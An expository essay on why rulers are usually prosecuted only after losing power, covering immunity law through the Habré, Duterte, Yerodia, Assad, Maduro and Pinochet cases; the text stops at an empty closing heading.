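# Why Heads of State Are Usually Held to Account Only After They Lose Power

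## What holding a ruler to account means

While heads of state and heads of government are in office, foreign courts generally may not try them, their own constitution may also shield them, and the police who would have to arrest them take orders from their government. Courts do sometimes try rulers for murder, torture or war crimes, but usually only after the ruler has lost office, a war or the support of allies.

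Hissène Habré ruled Chad from 1982 until 1990, when Idriss Déby overthrew him and he fled to Senegal. According to Human Rights Watch (2013), whose counsel had worked with his victims since 1999, judges indicted him in Senegal in 2000 and in Belgium in 2005. Senegalese police took him into custody only on 30 June 2013, more than 22 years after his fall. Macky Sall had won Senegal's presidency in 2012. On 25 June that year, according to the chronology *From exile to trial*, he announced that Senegal would try Habré, some weeks before the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, ordered the country to prosecute or extradite him.

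### Accountability, guilt and loss of office

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify his conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wanted a narrow definition because he thought the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". Under his definition, consequences must be possible but need not be imposed, so a ruler whom a court hears and acquits has still answered to it, but one who defends a massacre on television has answered to nobody. A companion paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, separates this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, the quality people praise in an official who is open about what he does. A ruler can choose whether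 to be open, but the mechanism does not depend on his willingness.

For rulers the definition needs to be a little narrower still, because Bovens also counts bad publicity as a consequence, and rulers can live with bad publicity for decades. A ruler is held to account when they have to answer for their acts before a body that can penalize them or remove them from office. By this definition, an arrest warrant that no police force carries out is only an attempt at accountability.

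Holding a ruler to account is different from establishing criminal responsibility, which concerns whether a person committed a crime. A person can be responsible for thousands of deaths without ever being held to account for them. It is also different from removal from office. Impeachment is the formal accusation of an officeholder, and removal is the later decision that ends the term.

In a single week of 2026, two members of one Philippine family had to answer to bodies with power over them, but only one risked prison. On 30 November the trial of Rodrigo Duterte, president from 2016 to 2022, opened at the International Criminal Court (ICC), the permanent court in The Hague for war crimes, crimes against humanity and similar offences. He denied the charges, which concern killings in his "war on drugs", and could face life in prison, according to Reuters' *Ex-Philippine leader Duterte goes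 on trial at ICC for alleged crimes against humanity* (2026). Four days later his daughter Sara, the vice president, testified at her own impeachment trial over "unexplained wealth". A guilty verdict would remove her from the vice presidency and bar her from elected office for good, according to AFP's *Duterte defends wealth, decries allies' 'persecution' at impeachment trial* (2026).

Electoral defeat, like removal, ends a ruler's term, but voters do not need a charge or evidence, and the loser does not have to explain any particular act to them. Voters can dismiss an honest government because of the price of rice, or re-elect a government that has committed murder. Defeat matters to accountability mainly because the loser gives up control of the police and the prosecutors.

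### Defences and procedural bars

A defendant can deny guilt, which is a defence, or argue that the court may not try him, which is a procedural bar. Judges can accept a procedural bar without forming any view of the facts. Duterte's side has used both. In his defence, his lawyers say that there was no state-wide policy of killing and that he is not responsible for murders by police and armed groups. They also argue that he is too frail to take part in his trial, and his supporters argue that the ICC lost its power over the Philippines when the country left the court in 2019. Neither of these procedural arguments has worked. ABC News' *Ex-Philippine President Duterte's trial opens at International Criminal Court* (2026) explains that an independent panel found him fit and that the court keeps jurisdiction over alleged crimes from before the withdrawal.

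Immunity is a bar to prosecution. The leading authority is the International Court of Justice's *Arrest Warrant of 11 April 2000* (2002), which the Democratic Republic of the Congo brought after a Brussels judge issued a warrant for its foreign minister, Abdulaye Yerodia Ndombasi. In the passages reprinted in the International Committee of the Red Cross's casebook as *ICJ, Democratic Republic of the Congo v. Belgium*, the judges call immunity "procedural in nature" and criminal responsibility a matter of substantive law. They held that immunity may block a prosecution for a time or for some offences, but cannot exonerate anyone. Unlike an acquittal, a successful plea of immunity therefore leaves the accusation open to be tried in another court or at a later date.

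The same judges distinguished immunity from jurisdiction, a court's legal power over a given kind of case. Belgium's statute gave its courts universal jurisdiction, the power to try certain grave crimes no matter who committed them or where, but the minister was still immune in those courts. A court can also lack jurisdiction over someone who has no immunity, as a Norwegian court ordinarily would if a Peruvian shoplifted in Lima.

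Lawyers still disagree about how to distinguish a defence from a procedural bar. Under the founding texts of several international tribunals, the accused cannot plead that they acted as an official. A writer in the legal magazine Counsel argues that these texts abolish a defence but leave a sitting head of state's procedural protection intact. The ICC's appeals judges took the opposite view in 2019.

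### Three kinds of court

A ruler can face the courts of his own country, the courts of another country, or an international tribunal.

A ruler's own courts have the simplest legal position, since international law gives no one immunity from the criminal courts of his own state, so any obstacles are domestic. A foreign court needs jurisdiction over crimes that mostly happened elsewhere, must respect the immunities that international law grants, and depends on extradition, in which one state hands a suspect over to another. An international tribunal is a criminal court that several states create together, or that the United Nations creates or agrees to. States deliver suspects to it by surrender, the equivalent of extradition. The International Criminal Court (ICC) has no police force, and Philippine authorities arrested Duterte in Manila on 11 March 2025 on a warrant that ICC judges had sent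 to Interpol (Human Rights Watch, 2026). Some courts combine national and international features. The Extraordinary African Chambers that tried Habré sat inside the Senegalese court system under an agreement with the African Union, with judges from Senegal and other African countries (*Towards a Trial of Hissene Habre*, 2013).

In 2002 the International Court of Justice relied on this range of courts to show that immunity does not amount to impunity. A foreign minister's own courts can try him, and his state can waive his immunity so that foreign courts can too. Once he leaves office, foreign courts can try him for what he did before or after his term, and for private acts during it. Certain international courts can try him even while he is in office. Judge Van den Wyngaert, dissenting, called all four possibilities "highly hypothetical". She wrote that trial at home and waiver both depend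 on the willingness of the state that appointed the suspect, and that unwillingness is the core of the problem. Congo had not prosecuted Yerodia, its former foreign minister. Her objection is stronger for heads of state, because a president may allow a minister to be prosecuted but is unlikely to approve his own prosecution.

### What protects a ruler

A ruler's first protection is control of the police and the courts, which requires no legal doctrine. A ruler who appoints the police chief and the chief prosecutor, and perhaps the judges, can prevent a case against him from being opened. He can also extend this protection beyond his term through an amnesty, which is a law or agreement that bars prosecution for past crimes.

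Presidential immunity is the protection a country's constitution gives its leader from the country's own courts. Its scope varies by country, and the people who can amend or reinterpret the constitution can narrow it.

Two further immunities limit foreign courts. The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that drafts codes of international law, has spent almost twenty years trying to define them. Under its *Immunity of State officials from foreign criminal jurisdiction* (2024), heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers have personal immunity (*ratione personae*), which covers everything they have done, privately or officially, before or during their term, and lapses when the term ends. Functional immunity (*ratione materiae*) protects any state official, but only for acts done in the exercise of public office, and it continues after the official has left. The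 draft articles that the Commission adopted on second reading in May 2026 list grave crimes to which functional immunity does not apply. Hua Deng, in Völkerrechtsblog's *Of Continuous Controversies and Unfinished Tasks* (2026), doubts that enough states act on such exceptions for them to count as existing law.

Both immunities are less secure than they look because they belong to the state, which can waive them. In *Immunity of State officials from foreign criminal jurisdiction*, Fife (2026) presented the new text as chair of the drafting committee and explained that a state holding a foreign official in custody must immediately notify the official's own state and give it enough information to invoke or waive immunity. The government that receives the notice may be the one that overthrew the official, and it could choose to waive immunity.

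Finally, there may be no court with both jurisdiction and custody, meaning physical control of the accused. This was true for Habré for years. Belgium had indicted him but did not have him in custody. Senegal arrested him in 2005, but its appeals court ruled that it had no jurisdiction over extradition and released him. A court in Chad sentenced him to death in 2008 while he was living in Dakar. Custody can also work against a ruler. In late November 2026 the Philippine Supreme Court dismissed petitions by three of Duterte's children against his arrest and transfer. He was already in The Hague, and the court said such relief "cannot be enforced extraterritorially", as The Jakarta Post's *Rodrigo Duterte's day of reckoning* (2026) reported.

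### The argument from power

These protections suggest an explanation of why rulers so rarely stand trial while they rule:

1. A trial needs someone able to seize the accused and carry out a sentence against the accused's will.
2. While rulers command the state's forces, nobody at home can do this and few abroad will.
3. So trial waits for the loss of power.
4. Nobody, then, would ever try an agent that never lost its advantage.

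The first premise is close to true by definition. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Olsen, who includes "building and applying capabilities for sanctioning inappropriate conduct" in accountability. Judge Rezek, in a separate opinion in the Congo case, made a related point, borrowed from the French jurist Claude Lombois, that searching for a suspect and handing him over are acts of restraint, and that a state's authority to restrain people stops at its border. Courts can convict an absent defendant, as Chad's did, but the sentence can't be carried out until someone catches him. ICWA's *At Duterte's trial in The Hague, international law in action* points out that the ICC requires the defendant to be present for the trial itself. Uhuru Kenyatta is a harder case for the premise, because he travelled to The Hague voluntarily in 2014 while president of Kenya.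 Prosecutors dropped the charges that year, so nobody learned whether he would have stayed for a sentence.

The argument depends more on its second premise. The claim about foreigners assumes that they are deterred by the consequences of acting. Rezek asked what would follow if many states copied Belgium, and recalled that the parties had discussed how European governments would react to a Congolese judge charging their own ministers. The ICC was under American sanctions on the day Duterte's trial opened. The claim about "nobody at home" is too strong if it covers everyone who holds high office, since Israeli prosecutors put Benjamin Netanyahu on trial in 2020 while he was prime minister. One can reply that a leader whose own police would arrest him does not command the state's forces in the relevant sense. That reply is reasonable in a single case, but if every ruler who is put on trial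 counts as having lost power for that reason, the argument is true by definition and explains nothing. It needs a way to measure a ruler's power before the arrest.

The third step follows only in a limited form. Loss of power may be necessary for a trial, but Habré's long exile shows that it is far from sufficient. A rival explanation is that personal immunity ends with office, so prosecutors who cared only about the law would also wait for a ruler's term to end.

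### Office and power

Telling those explanations apart requires distinguishing holding office from holding power, though the two usually go together. Holding office means occupying a constitutional post, with a start date and an end date. A ruler holds power when he can make police, soldiers, judges and allies act, or keep them from acting. Legal immunity follows office, so a president whose guards have deserted is still immune but may be jailed the same day. A retired strongman has lost his personal immunity, but he can be safe from arrest if his friends run the interior ministry.

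Duterte's case shows the difference between leaving office and losing power. He left the presidency in 2022 but was arrested almost three years later, after the alliance between his family and his successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., had publicly broken down. A Jakarta Post editorial argues that the shifting alliances helped to decide his handover to the ICC. The court's own pace also explains some of the delay, because its judges had issued the warrant only days before the arrest. Still, the warrant needed a government in Manila willing to act on it. Personal immunity cannot explain the timing, since Duterte's had ended in 2022.

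The last step of the argument depends only on power. An agent has a permanent advantage if it is stronger than every possible enforcer and cannot lose that superiority through death, elections, defeat or the defection of allies. No ruler has had such an advantage, because all rulers die. Some have come close enough to escape trial. Francisco Franco was still Spain's head of state when he died in 1975, and was never tried. Any claim about what would happen with an agent with a permanent advantage is an extrapolation, and it is only as sound as the claim that power, rather than the law of immunity, keeps rulers out of court.

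## Personal immunity of sitting leaders

Personal immunity is the strongest protection that international law gives a ruler, and the main legal reason for foreign prosecutors to wait until he has left office. France's highest court, the Court of Cassation, set out the rule at length in its *Ruling of 25 July 2025* (2025), when it had to decide whether French judges could seek the arrest of Bashar al-Assad of Syria. Under the ruling, the immunity bars both arrest and trial, and judges must consider it even if nobody pleads it.

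Personal immunity covers everything a leader did before taking office, so foreign courts cannot try a prime minister for an earlier murder until he leaves office. International courts can disregard the immunity if their founding texts exclude it.

### Congo against Belgium

Foreign ministers owe their personal immunity to the International Court of Justice's judgment in *Case Concerning the Arrest Warrant of 11 April 2000* (2002), Congo's suit over the Belgian warrant for Yerodia. The Brussels judge who issued the warrant alleged that in August 1998, before Yerodia became a minister, he made speeches inciting people to attack the Tutsi residents of Kinshasa, and that several hundred people died as a result. Twelve people living in Belgium, five of them Belgian citizens, had complained. The alleged acts took place outside Belgium, none of the victims was Belgian, and Yerodia was not in the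 country, so the judge relied on universal jurisdiction under a Belgian statute that also disregarded official immunity. He exempted official visits from the warrant because he considered arresting an invited guest a trap. Yerodia made such a visit in June 2000 and was not arrested.

Congo at first challenged Belgium's universal jurisdiction too, but it dropped that claim, and the court ruled only on immunity. Judges Higgins, Kooijmans and Buergenthal argued in a joint opinion that the court should have addressed jurisdiction as well.

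No treaty defines a foreign minister's immunities, so the judges relied on custom, the law that grows out of what states do in the belief that they are obliged to do it. They reasoned from the minister's job, which requires him to negotiate for his state, make binding commitments on its behalf, travel, and stay in touch with other governments. An arrest abroad would prevent him from doing this, and even the risk of arrest could keep him at home. The damage to his state would be the same whether he was on an official or a private trip, and whether the charge concerned official or private acts, recent or old. The judges concluded that his immunity must be complete for as long as he is in office.

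Belgium argued that war crimes and crimes against humanity were exceptions to immunity. Among other authorities, it cited a 2001 French decision that had stopped a prosecution of Muammar Gaddafi, then Libya's ruler, for terrorism. The French judges had written that terrorism was not among the exceptions, and Belgium inferred that some exceptions must exist. The International Court of Justice examined national laws, national rulings and the founding texts of the international tribunals, and found no exception that applied in national courts. By thirteen votes to three, it held that Belgium had wronged Congo merely by issuing and circulating the warrant, although no country had acted on it. By ten votes to six, it ordered Belgium to cancel the warrant, even though Yerodia had by then been out of government for ten months.

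The majority denied that this amounted to impunity, since a minister could still be tried at home, after a waiver, after leaving office, or before certain international courts. The first two routes depend on the suspect's own state, and Al-Khasawneh (2002), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Al-Khasawneh*, found the last two just as doubtful. The international tribunals of the day dealt only with Yugoslavia and Rwanda, and the future International Criminal Court would have no power over earlier crimes. Under the majority's wording, a former minister could not be tried abroad for his official acts, and Al-Khasawneh pointed out that most grave crimes are by definition acts of state. A minister who had organized a massacre as government policy might therefore never face a foreign court.

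The *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Van den Wyngaert* (2002), written by Belgium's appointee to the court, argues that the majority had no evidence of a custom protecting foreign ministers. States rarely prosecute one another's ministers, but they may hold back out of courtesy, for political reasons, or because their courts lack jurisdiction. Restraint creates law only if states believe that the law requires it, as the court's predecessor had held in 1927. The majority had instead drawn an analogy with diplomats and heads of state. Van den Wyngaert asked why the same analogy would not protect every cabinet member, since they all now represent their countries at meetings abroad.

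### The case for the rule and the case against it

Supporters of personal immunity begin with the equality of states. If French judges could try the president of Syria, France would be sitting in judgment on Syria, and in practice strong states would do this to weak ones. Al-Khasawneh answered that the duty to combat grave crimes ranks above ordinary custom and should prevail when the two conflict. He added that states already let foreign courts examine much of their own conduct, and found it hard to see why they should be more protective of their officials' crimes. The Court of Cassation, drawing on a 2012 International Court of Justice judgment on state immunity in civil cases, replies that there is no conflict, because rules on immunity determine which court may hear a case and not whether the conduct was lawful. This reply is logically sound, and it is satisfactory for victims who can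 go to a different court. Where no such court exists, victims are left in the same position as if the conduct had been lawful.

A more practical reason for immunity is that a president who risks arrest abroad may be unable to travel to negotiate a ceasefire. Al-Khasawneh accepted this for official missions, but he thought that only "a faint-hearted or ultra-sensitive Minister" would be troubled by an investigation abroad. Van den Wyngaert noted that Yerodia kept travelling after Belgium circulated the warrant, including to the United Nations in New York. Congo replied that Yerodia sometimes had to take roundabout routes. On this evidence, diplomacy justifies protecting official journeys but is a weaker reason to protect holidays. Both dissents are weaker against a president than against a minister, because Al-Khasawneh reasoned that a foreign minister does not personify the state as its head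 does.

Another argument for immunity is that if any magistrate anywhere can order the arrest of any foreign leader, some will do so for bad reasons, and governments will retaliate. Van den Wyngaert accepted that this risk might exist in the abstract, but pointed out that the Belgian judge had investigated for two years and that nobody accused him of relying on false evidence. To show that Belgium had not singled out Congo, she listed others who had faced complaints under the same statute: Pinochet of Chile, Sharon of Israel, Rafsanjani of Iran, Castro of Cuba and Habré of Chad. The list is evidence against discrimination, but it also gives some support to the fear of abuse, since all these complaints were made in the courts of one small country. Blanket immunity stops abusive cases, but it also stops well-founded ones.

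The most awkward objection is that, because the immunity ends with the office, it gives the rulers with most to fear from foreign courts the strongest reason to stay in power. A ruler who keeps his post by killing his opponents also prolongs his protection from prosecution for those killings. The French judges answer that personal immunity is temporary, but that is less reassuring in the case of Assad, who ruled for 24 years, than in the case of a president who respects a term limit. A better reply is that abolishing the immunity would change the incentive only a little. A ruler wanted abroad would lose the freedom to travel, but he would still be safest at home, protected by his own police, and would still have that reason to cling to office.

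### The warrant for Assad

On 5 and 21 August 2013 Syrian army units attacked civilians with sarin, a nerve gas, in several places including Eastern Ghouta, near Damascus. In March 2021 an association and a French-Syrian woman who said the attacks had targeted her family filed a complaint in France. Investigators found that the use of chemical weapons depended on a chain of command under President Assad's direct orders. On 13 November 2023 investigating judges in Paris issued an arrest warrant for Assad, who was still in power, for complicity in war crimes and crimes against humanity.

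French prosecutors asked the Paris appeal court to rule on whether the warrant was lawful, and the court upheld it in June 2024. The judges reasoned that gassing one's own population is not part of a head of state's normal functions, so immunity did not protect Assad. According to the Syrian Center for Media and Freedom of Expression's *Summary of the Judges' Motivation in Validating the Arrest Warrant*, they also considered it obvious that Syria would never prosecute Assad or waive his immunity, and no international court had jurisdiction because Syria had not joined the International Criminal Court. They therefore found that none of the routes to prosecution that the International Court of Justice had described in 2002 was open while Assad ruled.

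Assad fell from power in December 2024, before the Court of Cassation had heard the prosecutors' appeal. On 25 July 2025 the court annulled the warrant. It rejected the appeal judges' argument about normal functions because personal immunity also covers acts outside a ruler's functions. It also found no exception in customary international law for war crimes or crimes against humanity. A UN rapporteur had looked for such an exception in 2016 and found neither a rule nor a trend towards one, and the International Law Commission's 2024 draft contained none. French courts had left open the possibility of exceptions since the Gaddafi case, but this decision ruled them out for these crimes "as international law stands".

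The decision has drawn criticism on legal and moral grounds. Opinio Juris' *The French Court of Cassation Endorses Head of State Absolute Personal Immunity* (2025) faults the judges for leaving out evidence from the Second World War without explanation. The judge who prepared the case had expressly excluded that period before reporting that no foreign supreme court had limited personal immunity for international crimes. In Justice Info's *Heads of state immunity under debate*, a lawyer argued that immunity is wholly a matter of custom, which comes partly from national judges, so they are free to change it. That is a fair description of how custom changes, but a court that moves first exposes its country to the kind of judgment made against Belgium. In the International Commission of Jurists' *Un pas en avant, un pas en arrière* (2025), Mazen Darwish called the ruling an affront to victims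 who had waited twelve years.

Assad's fall did not make the old warrant valid, because the court judged it by the facts on the day it was issued. But the court said its ruling did not affect any warrant issued after he lost office. In a different case the same day, it also held that functional immunity does not cover genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. Within days, investigating judges in Paris signed a new warrant for the same attacks. The evidence was the same, but Assad no longer held office. This only partly fits the view that prosecutors wait because the law requires it, since investigating judges had issued the first warrant in 2023, while he was still in power. Even a valid warrant would have achieved nothing then, because Assad commanded the only police who could arrest him. After his fall he was in Russia, and the new warrant depended on some government being willing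 to arrest him.

### Who counts as a sitting leader

Personal immunity protects whoever holds the office, but states often disagree about who that is. The Court of Cassation refused to make the answer depend on recognition, the political act by which one government accepts another as legitimate. Otherwise, every state, "whether democratic or not", could authorize the prosecution of a foreign leader simply by ceasing to recognize him. The judges did not consider whether France still recognized Assad in 2023.

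American courts take the opposite approach. A 1976 statute gave judges the power to decide on the immunity of foreign states, but the Supreme Court held in *Samantar v. Yousuf* (2010) that it did not apply to individual officials. Judge-made law still governs their immunity, and it gives heavy weight to the executive branch's views. In the Indian Express, the law professor Shashank Maheshwari illustrates this with two cases. In 1990 a federal court in Florida denied head-of-state immunity to Manuel Noriega, the general who had run Panama until American troops seized him, because the United States had never recognized him as Panama's leader. In 1994 a federal court in New York granted it to Haiti's president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, whom the United States did recognize, in a suit accusing him of ordering a political assassination.

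Maheshwari concludes that the outcome of both cases depended on recognition, not on the gravity of the conduct. The comparison is imperfect because Aristide faced a civil suit and Noriega a criminal trial, but it distinguishes office from power unusually well. Noriega had commanded Panama's army and police without ever being its president. Aristide, in exile after a 1991 coup, commanded nobody but had immunity.

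Each approach has a weakness. The American one lets a government remove a foreign leader's protection by its own decision, while the French one protects anyone who holds on to the presidency, even by stealing an election.

### Maduro in New York

The United States stopped recognizing Nicolás Maduro as president of Venezuela in 2019 and backed his rival Juan Guaidó. In 2020 it charged Maduro with narco-terrorism, cocaine trafficking and weapons offences. He remained free for almost six years, until American troops raided Caracas on 3 January 2026, captured him and his wife, Cilia Flores, and took them to New York. Both have pleaded not guilty and are in a federal jail in Brooklyn. Because Washington had considered Maduro a private citizen since before the charges, immunity cannot explain the delay on the American side. The case was delayed because the United States did not have him in custody.

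On 2 September 2026, Maduro asked the court to dismiss the case. His lawyer, Barry Pollack, argued that no American court had ever tried a foreign leader whose own country recognized him as head of state when the charges were brought, according to ABC News' *Maduro seeks to have charges dismissed under immunity claims* (2026). Noriega's trial does not contradict this claim, because he was not Panama's president when American prosecutors charged him. Pollack also argues that functional immunity applies because the charges concern things Maduro did as an official.

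Prosecutors replied in October that Maduro and Flores were "former rogue officials of a formerly rogue state". They argued that courts owe "absolute deference" to the 2019 withdrawal of recognition (Bloomberg, 2026). They added that the United States now recognizes Delcy Rodríguez, Maduro's former vice president, as Venezuela's head of state, and that her government has not sought immunity for him.

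The defence replied in a memorandum of 9 November. The fullest account is *US Judge Seals Parts of President Maduro’s Sovereign Immunity Filing* in the Orinoco Tribune, which openly sides with Maduro. His lawyers say that immunity depends on a person's status on the day of arrest, and that on 3 January he was exercising the powers of the presidency, as the indictment acknowledges. The UN General Assembly had accepted his government's credentials at every session since 2019. American officials had dealt with him directly, including an envoy who met him in Caracas in January 2025. The lawyers call it "illogical, at best" to recognize Rodríguez, who was vice president only because Maduro had appointed her, while denying that Maduro was president.

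Under the French test, Maduro would almost certainly win the argument about his status, because he held office when the troops came and recognition is irrelevant. The outcome in New York depends on how far the judge defers to the executive. Maheshwari objects that the executive both decides on recognition and is prosecuting Maduro, and that a ruling against Maduro based on non-recognition would invite any powerful state to do the same to a rival's leader. This is a strong policy objection, but the precedents Maheshwari describes favour the prosecutors, who can also argue that Washington withdrew recognition seven years before the raid and so did not invent the position to justify it.

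In October prosecutors added a charge of conspiracy to commit torture, which requires that the defendant acted with public authority. The defence argued that this was an admission that Maduro's acts were official. In a filing of 30 November prosecutors answered that torture is illegal under Venezuelan law and that Venezuela has never approved the conduct as an exercise of its authority. They also pointed out again that Venezuela had not claimed immunity for the defendants, writing that if it had wanted to, "it could have done so". These points come from The Rio Times' *US Prosecutors Say Maduro Has No Immunity* (2026), which relied on another outlet's account of the filing.

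Judge Analisa Torres, who took over the case when Judge Alvin Hellerstein died in October, has set oral argument for 17 December 2026. The lawyers for Maduro and Flores will have 15 minutes each and the prosecutors 30, according to Diario Las Américas' *30 minutos, el tiempo que tendrán en total los abogados de Maduro* (2026). If she dismissed the charges, prosecutors could appeal, so Maduro would not necessarily be freed at once. If she rejects the motions to dismiss, the trial is due to begin in June 2027.

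### Immunity after a change of government

When a state neither claims immunity nor waives it, the prosecutors in New York treat its silence as a reason to refuse immunity. But in the Arrest Warrant case the International Court of Justice wrote that officials lose their immunity abroad if their state "decides to waive" it, which suggests that silence leaves it in place. French judges have to consider immunity even if no one raises it. Two days after the raid, Venezuela's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that the seizure had violated Maduro's personal immunity. Maduro's lawyers cite the speech as evidence that Venezuela never waived it. But the speech was a protest in a political body, and by the end of November the government in Caracas had made no known claim of immunity to the New York court.

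Rodríguez has reasons not to claim immunity for Maduro. Venezuela's Supreme Court made her acting president without declaring the presidency vacant, so a successful claim could free the man whose post she is filling. Making the claim would also set her against the United States, which removed him and now recognizes her. Noriega's case was similar. When an American appeals court upheld his conviction in 1997, it observed that the Panamanian government that replaced him had not sought immunity for him.

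Congo, by contrast, fought for Yerodia's immunity. It sued Belgium while he was its foreign minister and continued the case after he left the cabinet, and the judges found that Belgium had injured Congo, not him. As with waiver, the government in power decides whether to defend the immunity, and a ruler who has fallen no longer controls that government. Rodríguez's government could still file a claim before Torres rules, or it could send a formal waiver, which would undercut both of Maduro's arguments.

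## Functional immunity and the Pinochet case

If Judge Torres decides that Maduro was not Venezuela's head of state, Maduro's lawyers can still claim functional immunity, which covers official acts, whoever performed them. A former president can rely on it in a foreign court, and so can a retired border guard who once turned back a traveller on his government's orders. The reasoning is that an official act belongs to the state, so a court that punished the guard would be judging his government. The act still belongs to the state after he retires, so the immunity never expires. It does not cover private acts, such as a burglary he committed while off duty.

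Functional immunity is hard to apply to a crime that by definition involves officials. The 1984 UN Convention against Torture defines torture as deliberately inflicting severe pain or suffering for a purpose such as getting information, with the involvement or consent of a person acting in an official capacity. If a president orders his secret police to torture prisoners and the order is an official act, functional immunity covers it for the rest of his life, and no foreign court can try him for it unless his own state agrees. If the order is not an official act, it is hard to see how it can be torture under that definition.

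British judges had to find a way out of this in 1998 and 1999, when Spain asked for the extradition of Augusto Pinochet.

### The power Pinochet kept

General Pinochet seized power in Chile in September 1973. Chilean commissions later found that his government had killed at least 2,279 people for political reasons and tortured about 30,000. He lost a plebiscite on his rule in October 1988 and handed over the presidency in March 1990, which ended his personal immunity abroad.

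At home Pinochet gave up much less. He remained commander of the army for eight more years, under a constitution his own government had written. In May 1993, after a newspaper reported that a court would reopen a case about army payments to his son, soldiers in combat dress gathered opposite the presidential palace. When he retired from the army in March 1998, he took a seat in the Senate for life, which gave him parliamentary immunity from prosecution. In 1978 his junta had also decreed an amnesty covering the years in which the junta killed the most people. Victims' families had no criminal case against him personally in Chile until January 1998, when the Santiago judge Juan Guzmán Tapia accepted a complaint from the leader of the Communist Party.

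### The arrest in London

In Madrid, Judge Baltasar Garzón was investigating crimes by the Chilean and Argentine juntas. At the time, Spanish law let judges try certain grave crimes wherever they had taken place, though Spain's parliament later narrowed this power. In October 1998 Pinochet was in London for back surgery. Garzón sent an arrest warrant through Interpol, and on the night of 16 October British police arrested Pinochet at the clinic.

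The first warrant accused Pinochet of murdering Spanish citizens in Chile. This was a weak basis for extradition because British law required that British courts be able to try an equivalent case, and they could not ordinarily try a foreigner for murdering a Briton abroad. Within a week Garzón sent a second request alleging torture and hostage-taking. On 28 October the High Court nevertheless ruled for Pinochet, holding that a former head of state remained immune for what he had done in exercising public functions, even if it was criminal. He stayed in custody while the prosecutors appealed to the House of Lords, whose senior judges were then the country's highest court.

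Chile's elected government opposed the extradition, although it was a coalition of parties that had fought the dictatorship. It temporarily withdrew its ambassador from Madrid and sent lawyers to London to claim the immunity as Chile's own. The judges therefore knew what Chile wanted, whereas Torres may have to guess what Venezuela wants in Maduro's case.

### Two rulings in the House of Lords

A British statute of 1978 gives a foreign head of state the same privileges as an ambassador. A former ambassador stays immune for acts he performed in the exercise of his functions. The appeal therefore depended on whether torture could be one of the functions of a head of state.

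On 25 November 1998 the Lords ruled against Pinochet by three votes to two. Lord Steyn pointed out that on the High Court's reasoning Hitler's order to exterminate the Jews was an official act. Lord Nicholls wrote that international law had made torture and hostage-taking unacceptable for everyone, especially heads of state, and that the opposite conclusion "would make a mockery of international law". The dissenters, Lord Slynn and Lord Lloyd, thought that Pinochet had plainly acted through the machinery of government, and that even a grave crime can be an act of government. They believed states had not yet agreed to give up the immunity.

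The ruling lasted three weeks. Amnesty International had joined the case to argue against immunity, and after the ruling Pinochet's lawyers learned that Lord Hoffmann, one of the majority, was a director of a charity that Amnesty controlled. He had not disclosed this to the parties. Nobody alleged that he had been biased, but in December another panel set the judgment aside on the principle that no one may be a judge in his own cause.

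Seven judges reheard the appeal, and on 24 March 1999 they ruled against Pinochet by six votes to one. They did not all give the same reasons.

Lord Browne-Wilkinson, the presiding judge, relied on the Convention against Torture, which obliges every member state to prosecute or extradite any suspected torturer it finds on its territory. The Convention defines torture as involving official authority or consent, so immunity for official acts would protect almost every foreigner the duty was meant to reach. He concluded that states that joined the Convention could not have meant to keep that immunity. Lord Saville reasoned in much the same way. Lord Hope agreed on the result but stressed that Spain alleged a policy of torture, not an isolated case.

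Other judges gave the treaty a smaller role. Lord Hutton thought torture could not be a function of a head of state once international law forbade it. Lord Millett thought international law could not create a crime that only officials commit and also give those officials immunity from prosecution for it. Lord Phillips went furthest and doubted that functional immunity had ever applied to international crimes, since states had only recently begun to prosecute such crimes across borders and had never agreed on an immunity from such prosecutions.

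Lord Goff dissented. He argued that a state can waive its immunity, but that a waiver by treaty has to be express, and the Convention does not mention immunity. He thought that if its drafters had meant to expose former presidents to arrest abroad, one of them would surely have said so. He also denied that immunity would make the Convention useless, because most torturers stay in their own country, where immunity from foreign courts is irrelevant, and few governments would claim it for one who had travelled.

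Goff is persuasive about the drafting. The International Court of Justice took a similar view three years later in the Yerodia case, writing that treaties which oblige states to prosecute or extradite don't affect immunities under customary law, although that case concerned a serving minister. But Goff's confidence in governments is misplaced for the worst cases. Where torture was state policy, the people who ordered it are likely to have friends in the next government, or at least an army that the next government fears. Chile was claiming immunity for Pinochet when Goff gave his opinion.

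Browne-Wilkinson answered the puzzle by giving "official" different meanings in the definition of torture and in the law of immunity. An order to torture is official enough to meet the treaty's definition, but the same treaty prevents the state from claiming immunity on that ground. Because this solution depends on the treaty, it could not cover acts committed before the treaty applied.

### Why the date mattered

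Two dates limited the case. Extradition law required the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and six of the seven judges held that it must have been a crime in Britain when the accused did it, not just when the request arrived. Torture abroad became a crime in British law only on 29 September 1988, when section 134 of the Criminal Justice Act came into force. The second date concerned immunity. The Convention bound Spain from 1987 and Chile from late 1988, because Pinochet's own government had ratified it. On the view that prevailed, Pinochet lost his immunity for torture on 8 December 1988, when Britain's ratification made all three countries parties.

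Pinochet's government had committed most of its killings and torture in the 1970s. After the ruling, Britain could extradite him only for one act of torture in June 1989 and for conspiracy to torture during his last fifteen months in power. The hostage-taking charges did not fit the legal definition of that crime. He was still immune for murder, including the thousands of deaths after the coup, because nobody had argued that murder was an exception to the ordinary rule of immunity. Only Lord Millett would have let the older torture charges go ahead, because he believed that English courts had always had the power to try torture of this kind.

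Garzón responded by sending further cases from the last months of the dictatorship. In October 1999 a London magistrate approved extradition on 34 charges of torture and one of conspiracy.

### The release

Under British law the final decision belonged to a politician, the home secretary Jack Straw. Margaret Thatcher and the former American president George H. W. Bush had called for Pinochet's release, and Straw had twice allowed the case to proceed. In January 2000, after doctors had examined Pinochet, Straw announced that he was inclined to let him go because he was too ill to stand trial. Belgium and several human rights groups went to the High Court, which ordered Straw to show the medical report to the four countries that wanted to try Pinochet: Spain, Belgium, France and Switzerland. Some of their experts disputed it. On 2 March, after Pinochet had been detained for 503 days, Straw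 ended the proceedings.

Pinochet landed in Santiago the next day. He got up from his wheelchair on the tarmac to greet his supporters, and the commander of the army was the first to welcome him.

### The cases in Chile

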